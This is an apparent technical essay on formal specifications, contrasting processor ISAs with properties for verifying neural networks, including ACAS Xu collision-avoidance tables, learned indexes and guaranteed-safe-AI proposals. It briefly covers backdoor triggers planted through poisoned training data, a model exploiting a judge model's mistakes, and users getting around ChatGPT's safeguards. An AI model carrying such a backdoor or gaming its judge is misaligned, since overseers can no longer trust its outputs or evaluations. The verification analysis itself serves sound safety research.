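An ISA is an unusually good specification, even though it doesn't specify timing. It is exact, covers nearly every legal case, and doesn't depend on any one implementation, and people can run and test it.

For almost any instruction and state, the ISA determines either the next state or an exception. Arm labels most of the remaining cases UNPREDICTABLE. In these cases, the processor may do anything that a program with the same or lower privileges could achieve with other instructions, as long as it doesn't hang. Although these gaps are labelled and limited, they still cause mistakes. Reid found that many v8-M tests relied on UNPREDICTABLE behaviour. This had gone unnoticed because real processors usually behaved as the tests expected.

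An exact specification lets a solver detect a single wrong bit. Even the sign of zero matters. When Arm measured how much of the specification its tests exercised, it found that one floating-point test produced +0.0 but never −0.0. English prose is rarely as precise. For example, Reid shows a rule about entering lockup, parts of which are marked as out of date, misleading, ambiguous and untestable.

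An ISA also has to apply to future processors. A test that requires an unused register field to be zero may pass on every current chip, but it is wrong if the ISA reserves that field for future use. A specification copied from a single design would include such incidental behavior and any bugs in the design.

Running a specification is straightforward when each instruction has only one correct result. When several results are allowed, as with the order in which cores see each other's writes, there is no single result to compare an implementation with. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, therefore ask only that a program can compute whether the specification allows a given observed behaviour. Engineers can then test an implementation against the specification without writing down the expected result of every test.

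### When proofs become cheap

In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, and in some cases first patched bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel had taken 20 person-years.

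Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing suits AI because a checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI can try again. But the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. So as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod note that each rigorous specification of a widely used system has taken a substantial group of researchers many years to produce. They estimate that the specifications and tools the industry needs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

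AI can reduce this work when a good description already exists. For Ueyama and Shinagawa's AI-assisted x86 model, Intel had already decided what each instruction does and written it down. Some useful properties also need little specification. Almost any program should avoid memory errors, for example, and one of the October proofs shows that certain test programs for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

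Specifications are likely to be the hardest part to obtain where there is no manual and such general properties aren't enough. Even when a specification is adapted from a published model, people have to check it. When an AI agent adapted an existing memory model for their RISC-V specification, Lee and Kang reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions by hand.

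## Choosing a specification for a trained network

An ISA works as a specification because it is exact, covers nearly every case, applies to any implementation, and can be run and tested. Engineers who verify a trained network usually have no such document and must choose what to prove. They can write exact formulas for many useful properties, but a bad network may satisfy those too. For example, a classifier that answers "dog" for every picture is perfectly robust, because changing the picture never changes the answer.

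### How researchers classify network properties

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) collects the properties that researchers had been testing and verifying, and sorts them by meaning. The categories include robustness, relations between inputs and outputs, invariance, monotonicity and fairness. The paper also distinguishes properties by how many runs of the network it takes to expose a violation. A single run can show that an output is too large, but it takes two to show that a network treats two similar applicants differently. A property that compares runs is called a hyperproperty.

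Later classifications regroup these categories and add to them. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) also separates yes-or-no properties from quantitative ones, such as how long a controller keeps a pole balanced. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) uses three groups: properties of the regions around known data, of all inputs, and those that depend on what the inputs mean. The paper also includes agreement between two networks, which the 2018 survey left out. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies properties by their logical form, which largely determines how hard they are to check.

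### Functions with one right answer

For a few tasks, a formula determines the output completely. Bollig gives one for sorting:

```
for all x:  the entries of f(x) are in increasing order,
            and f(x) is a rearrangement of x
```

For the input (3, 1, 2), only (1, 2, 3) satisfies both conditions. If an engineer forgot the second one, a network that returned (0, 0, 0) for every input would pass.

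Bollig observes that sorting isn't a typical task for machine learning, because there is no hidden pattern to discover in data. Complete references exist mainly for networks that replace an existing table or program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example of another kind, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as Python code, and the researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the method adds all numbers correctly.

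Even a complete specification can go wrong when engineers translate it into a network's numbers. Suppose an input is either "yes" or "no", encoded as 1 and 0. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verifiers usually allow every value between 0 and 1, because treating the two as separate cases makes the proof require much more computation. The network then has to behave correctly at values like 0.97, which match no real input, so it may fail verification even if it is right on every real input.

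### Ranges and orderings

Most specifications only rule out some of the possible outputs. The oldest benchmark for network verifiers, ACAS Xu, involves a network that helps an aircraft avoid another one. From five measurements, including distance and speeds, it chooses a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for the benchmark, including this one:

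```
if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching,
then f(x) is not "clear of conflict"
```

A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy this property, even if the turn led straight into an aircraft on the left.

Monotonicity puts outputs in order without setting their values:

```
for all x, x′:  if x ≤ x′ then f(x) ≤ f(x′)
```

In Seshia and colleagues' loan example, x and x′ describe two applicants who are identical except that the second has a higher income. If the network approves the applicant who earns $30,000, it must also approve the one who earns $40,000. A network that approved everyone with an income above one dollar would also meet this requirement.

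Developers can also build such properties into a network instead of checking for them afterwards. *SMiLE* (2025) presents a method that provably enforces monotonicity, robustness and fairness over all inputs. Its experiments used small networks, and the widest layer in the main monotonicity network had 64 units.

Each property added to a network's specification excludes more bad networks, but nobody can tell when there are enough properties, because there is no complete list to check them against. Centaur's engineers could tell which instructions still lacked a proof because the ISA lists every instruction.

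### Robustness around given inputs

Local robustness requires that small changes to one given input x₀ leave the label unchanged:

```
for all x:  if distance(x, x₀) ≤ ε then label(x) = label(x₀)
```

Here x₀ could be a photograph of a stop sign, and ε could allow each pixel's brightness to change by 1%. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that research still concentrates on robustness, because a full functional specification is often impractical or impossible while robustness remains well defined. The formula doesn't need a definition of a stop sign, but a network that labels all of these pictures as speed limit signs also satisfies it. Engineers can rule this out by also requiring the correct label, but only near pictures in a labelled dataset.

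Extending the formula to every pair of nearby pictures makes it far too strict. If brightness varies continuously, a series of changes smaller than ε can turn any picture into any other. Each change must preserve the label, so only constant classifiers, which give every picture the same label, satisfy the formula. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer definition that allows the label to change near the boundary between two labels. Useful classifiers can satisfy this definition, but constant ones still do too.

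Robustness also treats all errors alike. Seshia describes tests of an automatic braking system in which the network misclassified many pictures. Some of these errors were harmless, but another was a real hazard.

### Changes that should not matter

Some specifications identify inputs that should receive the same answer:

```
for all x, x′:  if x and x′ differ only in ways that
                should not matter, then f(x) = f(x′)
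```

Bollig's example is a network that predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of a group of people. Its prediction shouldn't depend on the order of the ages in the input. A network that always predicted zero votes would satisfy this requirement.

Fairness can take the same form. If two loan applications differ only in gender, the decision should be the same. A network can pass this test and still make bad decisions, such as lending only to people with no income. Other definitions compare groups and require, for example, that men and women have the same probability of approval. A specification of this kind must also state how applicants are distributed.

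A change of order or gender is easy to define exactly, but a change in what a picture shows is harder to define. Seshia and colleagues suggest that a car detector should give the same answer wherever the car appears. But moving the car uncovers part of the background, and the original picture doesn't show what was behind the car.

### Agreement with another network

A developer who compresses a large network can use the original as the specification:

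```
for all x in R:  label_small(x) = label_large(x)
```

R is the set of inputs that matter. The weakness of this specification is that the small network must reproduce the large one's errors. If the large network mistakes some stop signs for speed limit signs, a small network that classified them correctly would fail verification.

A looser version, ε-equivalence, requires the two networks' numerical outputs to be within ε of each other. If the original scores "dog" at 0.503 and "cat" at 0.497, while the copy scores them at 0.498 and 0.502, each score has changed by only 0.005, but the answer has changed from "dog" to "cat". Top-k equivalence avoids this by comparing the highest-ranked labels instead of the scores.

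The tools still make such properties awkward to state. VNN-LIB, the usual language for giving properties to verifiers, can refer to only one network at a time. It is also verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues report that a one-line definition of robustness takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB for a set of small images.

### Hidden triggers and damaged weights

The formulas above all require something of every input, or every pair of inputs, of a certain kind. Wurm also considers security properties that take other forms, including one for backdoors. An attacker who supplies training data can teach a network to give a chosen answer whenever a certain mark, the trigger, appears in the input. A network has a backdoor if

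```
there is a trigger t such that, for all x in A:
    f(x with t added) = the attacker's chosen answer
```

where A is a set of ordinary inputs. Wurm proved that when the trigger is made from a fixed set of values, detecting it is a harder class of problem than checking robustness. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no practical number of robustness checks can replace the search for a trigger. Monotonicity and one form of fairness, by contrast, are no harder than output ranges, and existing range checkers can decide them.

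Wurm treats damage to the stored weights separately. A proof might have to cover every small error that radiation or an attacker could introduce into memory. The weights then become unknowns that multiply other unknowns, so the formulas are no longer linear. This makes verification harder even for networks without ReLU, for which the usual verification problems are easy. Neither kind of property concerns accuracy, so a network with no backdoor can still mislabel ordinary photographs.

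The table compares the main candidates on the four features that make an ISA usable:

| Candidate | Exact | Coverage | Independent of any one network | Easy to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete function | Yes | Every input in its domain | Yes | Yes |
| Ranges and orderings | Yes | Rules out some outputs | Yes | Checks an answer but can't supply it |
| Robustness | Yes | Small regions around chosen inputs | Yes | Needs a search of each region |
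| Invariance | If the change has a formula | Relates inputs without fixing an answer | Yes | Checks pairs of inputs |
| Agreement | Yes | Every input in the chosen set | No | Yes |

Only a complete function has all four features, and most tasks for which people train networks don't have one.

### Why perception resists a complete specification

A formula for "pedestrian" would have to take the brightness of every pixel and return true or false. People recognise pedestrians from the front or back, half hidden by a van, or as a few dark pixels in the rain, and nobody has been able to state what the pixels in all these views have in common. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception.

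The pixels may not determine whether a person is in the road. A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus can look the same to a camera as a person standing in the road, and then no formula over a single picture can classify both scenes correctly.

Labelled data specify the correct answer only for the pictures in the dataset. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. The largest training sets that Cordeiro and colleagues mention contain hundreds of millions of items. Most of the remaining pictures are meaningless noise, so the network's answers for them don't matter, but the rest include pictures of every real scene that nobody photographed.

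A specification therefore also needs to separate realistic pictures from noise. The data manifold is the set of inputs a network will receive in practice, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers commonly substitute a small region around each training picture. The required answers and the inputs they apply to then both come from the dataset, so a proof covers a pedestrian in an unusual pose only if somebody has labelled a very similar picture.

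Computer graphics offer a partial way out. Seshia and colleagues propose starting with a description of a scene, such as the positions of cars and people, and using a program to draw the picture. They call the resulting property semantic robustness:

```
for all scenes s, s′:  if s and s′ are similar,
    then f(draw(s)) and f(draw(s′)) are similar
```

This covers changes that alter many pixels but hardly affect the meaning, such as moving a car slightly. The description also records whether a pedestrian is present, so engineers could require the right answer as well as a consistent one. But the proof would cover only scenes that the program can draw, and it would depend on how closely the drawings match real camera images. Seshia instead recommends starting with a requirement on the whole vehicle that isn't defined in terms of pixels, such as a minimum distance from obstacles.

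### Behaviour documents for language models

Anthropic has published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec for its models. These documents apply to a wide range of conversations and don't depend on one set of weights, so they have two of an ISA's four features. Both are written in English, as parts of Arm's manuals were. Arm's architects could decide which reading was correct and express it as an exact change to registers and memory, but a clause about harm or honesty has no such exact meaning.

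Consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, an example from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A first attempt at a formula is

```
for all conversations c and replies r:
    if the model can reply r to c, then r is not harmful
```

Language models usually choose each word at random, using probabilities that the network computes. The standard formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero. Unless the software discards unlikely words, almost any text is a possible reply, and nearly every model would break the rule. A more realistic version sets a limit p:

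```
for all conversations c:
    probability of a harmful reply to c  ≤  p
```

Somebody still has to define "harmful". Advice to exercise hard every day may help one reader and injure another who has a heart condition they didn't mention. As with the photograph on the bus, the network's input doesn't determine the right answer. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a robust definition would need a very detailed model of the world. They also consider forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

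A model that refused every request would satisfy even a perfect version of this rule. A second clause could require helpful answers, but the formulas would then have to specify how much risk is acceptable in a helpful answer.

Developers could instead have another AI model judge each reply. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context), and they put an English text interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2. If the judge is fixed, the rule is exact and easy to run, because a reply is acceptable whenever the judge accepts it. But the proof would show only that the judge accepts the model's replies, even where the judge is wrong. A model trained to satisfy the judge might also learn to exploit its mistakes, which is an example of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

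A few clauses are much easier to formalise. If a rule forbids a model from sending an email without the user's approval, ordinary software can detect and block any unapproved attempt. The formula does not cover the judgement about what the email should say.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, much as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict safety standards. They consider testing insufficient. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

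Their proposal has three parts. A world model predicts the consequences of an AI's actions, a safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier checks the actions against both. If an AI proposes new settings for an electricity grid, the check could be

```
for all states s′ that the world model allows
after action a in state s:   no line in s′ is overloaded
```

The specification now concerns the grid, so nobody has to define correct behaviour for the neural network that proposed the settings. The check still needs a performance requirement alongside it, because an AI that switched off the whole grid would never overload a line.

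The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues bound the effect of the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, the bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's lander, but no proof covered the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, so proving that a chatbot never misinforms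 would require predicting who will see its replies and what they will believe.

Much of the dispute concerns machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by one of the proposal's co-authors, replies that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it errs on the side of caution. The check could reject any sequence whose proteins might let a virus enter a human cell. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't need to predict the course of a disease, which answers Dickson's demand for a whole-body simulation. It doesn't cover DNA that causes harm by another route, such as direct insertion into a cell with gene-editing tools,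 which Dickson also mentions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals need biology far beyond the state of the art.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, describes a simpler check in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. Checking whether a sequence is on the list is exact, covers every input and is easy to run. The board still makes the biological judgement, and the proof won't reveal any mistakes it makes.

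The two sides largely agree about chatbots. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety and recommends the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. Ammann also says the proposal doesn't seek guarantees about large AI models themselves. Hatfield-Dodds objects in the comments that advocates cite closed domains to show the approach is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to show it is necessary. This objection is strong against any claim to cover general AI, but weaker against a checker that controls one machine or grid.

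Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper had appeared less than a year earlier.

Dickson predicted that AI would be a major help only once it was superintelligent, if at all, because modelling and specification were harder than proving. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as Dickson thought likely, and has helped turn Intel's x86 manual into a formal model.

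Learned models of the physical world don't have such a manual. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) envisions a next generation of AI agents with world models that are both learned and open to formal analysis. It cites earlier work on learning models whose error can be measured. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on. Errors can also enter through the model's observations or memory, or when the system evaluates and carries out a plan, and they can persist when the model updates itself.

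## Networks that replace a table or a program

Some trained networks have a complete reference because their developers trained them to imitate an existing table or program. The best-studied examples are the networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose turn advice came up earlier as a benchmark for network verifiers.

### The ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu is designed for unmanned aircraft. Its reference is a table with seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a version with 120 million grid points. The table holds a score for each of the five possible actions at every point, a total of 600 million numbers that take up over 2 gigabytes.

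Engineers computed the scores by treating an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation for an open-source system inspired by ACAS Xu. All scores start at zero, and the computer repeatedly applies

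Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. R is a reward that penalises near collisions and, among other things, unnecessary alerts. T is the probability of reaching s′, and γ gives later rewards less weight. Suppose, ignoring γ, that flying straight leads to a state worth −100 with probability 1/4 and otherwise to one worth 0. Its score is −25. A turn that costs 3 and leads only to states worth 0 scores −3, so the table recommends the turn.

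On its grid, this table has all four features that make an ISA usable. The table defines which action to choose, but doesn't by itself guarantee that aircraft following it stay apart.

Julian and colleagues used a network to save memory. They estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit on certified aircraft computers, which are old and expensive to replace. Their first network took up 2.4 megabytes. Its chosen action differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, and it ran 50 times slower than a table lookup. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous actions and nine values of the time variable. Only one runs for a given state, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

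The final networks also did slightly better than the table in 10 million simulated encounters, with 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47. However, they reversed the direction of a turn more often. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the networks' scores changing smoothly between grid points, where the table uses the scores of the nearest point. Some of the networks' disagreements with the table may therefore be improvements.

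### The ten properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of a set of 45 such networks, each with 300 ReLUs. In these networks, the best option is the one with the lowest score.

| | Situation | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other aircraft distant and much slower | Cost of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time |
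| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst action | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | Directly ahead, approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 |
| 4 | Directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 |
| 5 | Near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 |
| 6 | Far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Ran out of time |
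| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Weak left or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 |
| 9 | Nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 |
| 10 | Far away, previous advice strong left | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 |

Katz and colleagues later judged the failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Property 8 failed at an input where the network's advice differed from the table's, which they considered a real error. Checking property 6 took 50 hours for a single network. Solvers have since become much faster, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists many ACAS Xu checks that took 1 to 30 seconds.

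Even all ten properties together would be far weaker than agreement with the table. Property 3, for example, applies only when the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, both angles are within narrow ranges, and both aircraft are fast. It covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input space (the product of the fractions of the five input ranges), and even there it rules out only one of the five actions. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks". The properties also do not cover how an encounter develops over time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports a safety failure found by including the aircraft's movement in the analysis.

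Properties written by hand can also disagree with the reference. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten properties on ACAS Xu tables and reported that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail for at least two of the five previous actions. These failures are weaker evidence against the properties than they seem, because properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous actions that Katz and colleagues had excluded. Properties 1 and 2 concern the sizes of scores, which the compressed tables in this check don't store, so the check can't have used the original wording of those two properties.

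### Turning the table into lemmas

The table could generate a much stronger set of lemmas automatically. Nearest-point lookup gives each grid point a cell, which contains all the inputs that are closer to it than to any other grid point. For a cell C and a tolerance ε, the lemma is

```
for all x in C:
    table cost in C of the action f chooses at x
        ≤  lowest table cost in C  +  ε
```

The following numbers are invented. The last column shows ranges that a verifier has proved for the network's outputs over the whole cell.

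| Action | Table's cost | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 120 | 110 to 131 |
| Weak left | 40 | 35 to 46 |
| Weak right | 43 | 38 to 52 |
| Strong left | 41 | 37 to 49 |
| Strong right | 75 | 66 to 83 |

With ε = 5, the network may choose any action whose table entry is at most 45, which allows weak left, weak right and strong left. Its output for weak left never exceeds 46, and its outputs for "clear of conflict" and strong right never fall below 66. The network therefore never chooses a forbidden action, and the lemma holds. The output ranges don't determine which of the other three actions it chooses, but the lemma allows any of them.

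With ε = 0, the network must choose weak left everywhere in the cell. If it scored strong left 40 and weak left 42 at just one input, it would choose strong left there and the lemma would be false, although strong left is only 1 worse in the table. Julian and colleagues report that the best two actions have similar scores in many states, so small errors often change the choice. A tolerance replaces exact agreement with a form of refinement, in which the specification permits several actions.

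The tolerance also limits the total loss. If each decision loses at most ε more than the best one, then n decisions lose at most nε more on average than the best possible sequence. For 60 decisions with ε = 5, the limit is 300, which designers can compare with the penalty for a near collision. The limit is guaranteed only if the table's scores are exact and the aircraft behave as modeled.

There would be 120 million lemmas, or about 2.7 million per network. At one second each, checking them would take almost four years on one processor. Like Centaur's decode lemmas, they don't depend on each other, so a thousand processors could check them in a day and a half. Nobody would have to write them by hand, since the table supplies every number except ε.

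The number that would fail is harder to estimate. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their tables. The networks matched the tables in at least 92% of the states where the table entry is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where the entry is a turn. However, their five tables have about 450 million states in total, compared with 120 million in the table Julian and colleagues used. The networks may therefore have been trained on a different version of the tables, which could explain part of the mismatch.

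### Between the grid points

The model behind the table was solved only at the grid points, so the answers between them come from the lookup rule. Suppose the table says "strong left" at 1,000 feet and "clear of conflict" at 1,100. Nearest-point lookup switches between the two advisories at 1,050 feet. A network might switch at 1,044 feet, where its outputs for the two advisories cross. It would then agree with the table at both grid points but disagree between 1,044 and 1,050 feet.

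To match the lookup rule exactly, the network's outputs would have to cross at precisely 1,050 feet, and likewise at all other such boundaries in the table. Training practically never achieves this. But the lookup rule isn't more correct than the network at 1,047 feet, because nobody has calculated the best action there.

A looser rule uses boxes with grid points at their corners and lets the network choose any action that the table gives at one of those corners. In the example, either action is then acceptable anywhere between 1,000 and 1,100 feet. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* takes this approach. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), that work covered 304,000 boxes from a slice of the table with both speeds fixed and vertical separation already lost. A fast verifier checked every box first, and slower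 solvers then checked the boxes it had left undecided.

The corner rule has its own weaknesses. If the corners include both strong left and strong right, the rule allows the network to choose either one anywhere in the box. If they include only strong left and "clear of conflict", the rule rejects weak left, which might be a sensible compromise.

### Correcting the network with part of the table

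If some boxes fail the check, the system can store the table's entries for them in a second, much smaller table, called a safety net, and consult it before running the network. The combination then satisfies the rule in every box, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a larger safety net.

Christensen and colleagues used a simpler method to build safety nets for two open-source systems. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the right answer wherever the network was wrong. The horizontal system has 40 networks with 53,792 points each, about 2.2 million in total, which is few enough to check without a solver. Because the aim was to memorise a known table, they trained and tested on the same data, which would be a serious mistake in most machine learning. In the best designs, the networks were right for at least 97% of the points. The networks and stored corrections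 together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller than the table for vertical ones.

This guarantees the right answer at every grid point but nowhere else. Rounding each input to the nearest grid point before running the network would extend the guarantee to all inputs, so a system built on an approximate network could still match the nearest-point table exactly. But rounding removes the smooth behaviour between grid points that Julian and colleagues credited with avoiding some near collisions.

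If the goal is exact agreement with the table, the network may be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed five tables of 944 megabytes each into binary decision diagrams, the graphs that GL uses for Boolean formulas. Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and gives the same action as its table at every grid point. Together they need about 12 megabytes, well below the 120 that older aircraft computers could hold. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams were on average 25 to 70 times faster than the networks. Checking a property takes a few operations on the diagrams and covers the whole table.

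The diagrams store only the best action, while the original table stores a score for each of the five actions. ACAS Xu needs the scores to combine its advice when several aircraft are nearby. Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger, so a network still has an advantage in that case. When only one other aircraft is nearby, the original reason for using a network has largely gone.

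### Learned database indexes

A database index finds where a record is stored. The usual method keeps the keys in sorted order and searches them, while a learned index uses a trained model to predict a key's position. Learned indexes are attractive because they can be smaller and faster. *NN4SysBench*, by Lin, He and colleagues, includes them in a set of verification benchmarks from databases, operating systems and computer networks. Lin and colleagues warn that neural networks in computer systems may perform much worse in the worst case even when they improve average performance.

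For a learned index, the sorted list of keys is a complete reference. Suppose the model predicts position 0.1 × key for these eight keys:

| Key | 3 | 8 | 15 | 21 | 40 | 42 | 57 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Prediction | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 |

The largest error is 2, for key 90, so the index searches every position within 2 of the prediction. For key 42, it searches positions 3 to 6 and finds the key at 5.

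Checking the eight stored keys proves that lookups are correct for every possible key. A stored key always lies within the searched range. The search can't find a key that isn't stored, so it correctly reports that the key is missing, however bad the prediction. The same argument works for a million keys, and the check needs only a million runs of the model. If the largest error is 100, the index searches at most 201 positions, which takes 8 comparisons, while a binary search of the whole list takes 20.

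One badly predicted key widens the search range for all the others. Without key 90, the largest error in the example would be 0.9. A designer can keep badly predicted keys in a separate ordinary index, which serves the same purpose as a safety net.

Range queries need more than this. To list all keys from 30 upwards, the index has to find the place where 30 would go, between 21 and 40, although 30 isn't stored. A bad prediction could now produce a wrong answer. If E is the largest error on the stored keys, the property to prove for each pair of neighbouring keys is

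```
for all k with key[i] < k < key[i+1]:
    i − E  ≤  f(k)  ≤  i + 1 + E
```

If f never decreases, checking its predictions for the stored keys is enough to bound its error for all the keys between them. The prediction for a key k lies between the predictions for the two neighbouring stored keys, which are already known to be within E of their positions.

If a trained network is not monotone, a verifier has to check each gap. *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* (Tan, Zhu and Guo) uses learned indexes as the case study for Ouroboros, a framework that builds networks to meet constraints on their inputs and outputs. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the framework as a loop of training and verification. A developer can retrain a network that fails verification, whereas Centaur's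 engineers had to prove whatever the designers produced. Somebody still has to supply the specification. This is easy for an index, because the sorted list determines the correct answers, but a network that schedules jobs in an operating system has no such list.

### Networks that do arithmetic

Addition is completely defined, so a network trained to add can be checked on every possible input if there are few enough. Suppose a transformer, the type of network used in language models, is trained to add two numbers modulo 113. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so running it on all of them either proves it correct or finds every mistake. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, which is too many to test, so a proof for those has to use the network's structure.

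An engineer can choose weights that make the structure obvious. For two bits a and b and a carry c, let t = a + b + c, and let the network compute

```
d = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2)
s = t − 2d
```

When t = a + b + c is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the carry-out d is 0, 0, 1 or 1 and the sum bit s is 0, 1, 0 or 1. In every case 2d + s = a + b + c, which is the one-bit version of the lemma for the 4-bit adder. By the same algebra, 64 copies of the one-bit network can be joined into a network that adds any two 64-bit numbers correctly.

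Trained weights would only approximate these formulas, but the theorem can still be exact. Suppose each of the 64 stages is trained separately and differs from the formulas by at most 0.005. Neither formula has a slope steeper than 1, so an error in the incoming carry doesn't grow, and each stage adds at most another 0.005. Every output is therefore within 64 × 0.005 = 0.32 of the right bit, so rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right answer. The lemma for one stage has to cover carries such as 0.97 and 1.2 as well as exactly 0 and 1, because an earlier stage may produce them. ACAS Xu has no such margin, since its best two actions can have almost equal scores.

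The proof works because the carry has a known place between the stages. If a developer trains one network on complete sums, the carry may not have one. Tegmark's toy example avoided this problem because the proof was about the extracted program. To conclude that the network itself always adds correctly, one would also have to prove that it agrees with the program on every input.

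## Making sure the proof is about the network that runs

A proof about a trained network is a proof about some mathematical description of it, but what runs on an aircraft or a phone is a program on a chip. Centaur's engineers closed the same gap by generating the functions in their theorems from the SystemVerilog text that also produces the circuit. For networks, the nearest thing to a common source is a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving networks between programs:

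```
trained weights --> ONNX file --> program in limited precision --> chip
                        |
                        v
        real-number model + VNN-LIB query --> proof
```

The developer trains the network in a framework such as PyTorch and exports it to a file. A verifier reads the file and a query that specifies the property, and usually treats the network as a function on real numbers. A code generator or runtime separately turns the file into a program. Some developers instead deploy directly from the training framework, so the proof is about the exported copy rather than the network that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues note that most research papers assume, without stating it, that the guarantee also holds for the original network.

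### What an ONNX file leaves open

An ONNX file lists a network's operations, their connections, and the weights. ONNX's documentation explains the operations in words, with no formal semantics. In 2024 its entry for convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across a picture, described the operator only as one that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Other entries refer the reader to PyTorch or similar libraries for details. The operations also change between versions, so a file's meaning depends on its version number. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 versions of the operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates.

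Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels at which one can describe a network:

| Level | What the description settles | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical functions | The number format |
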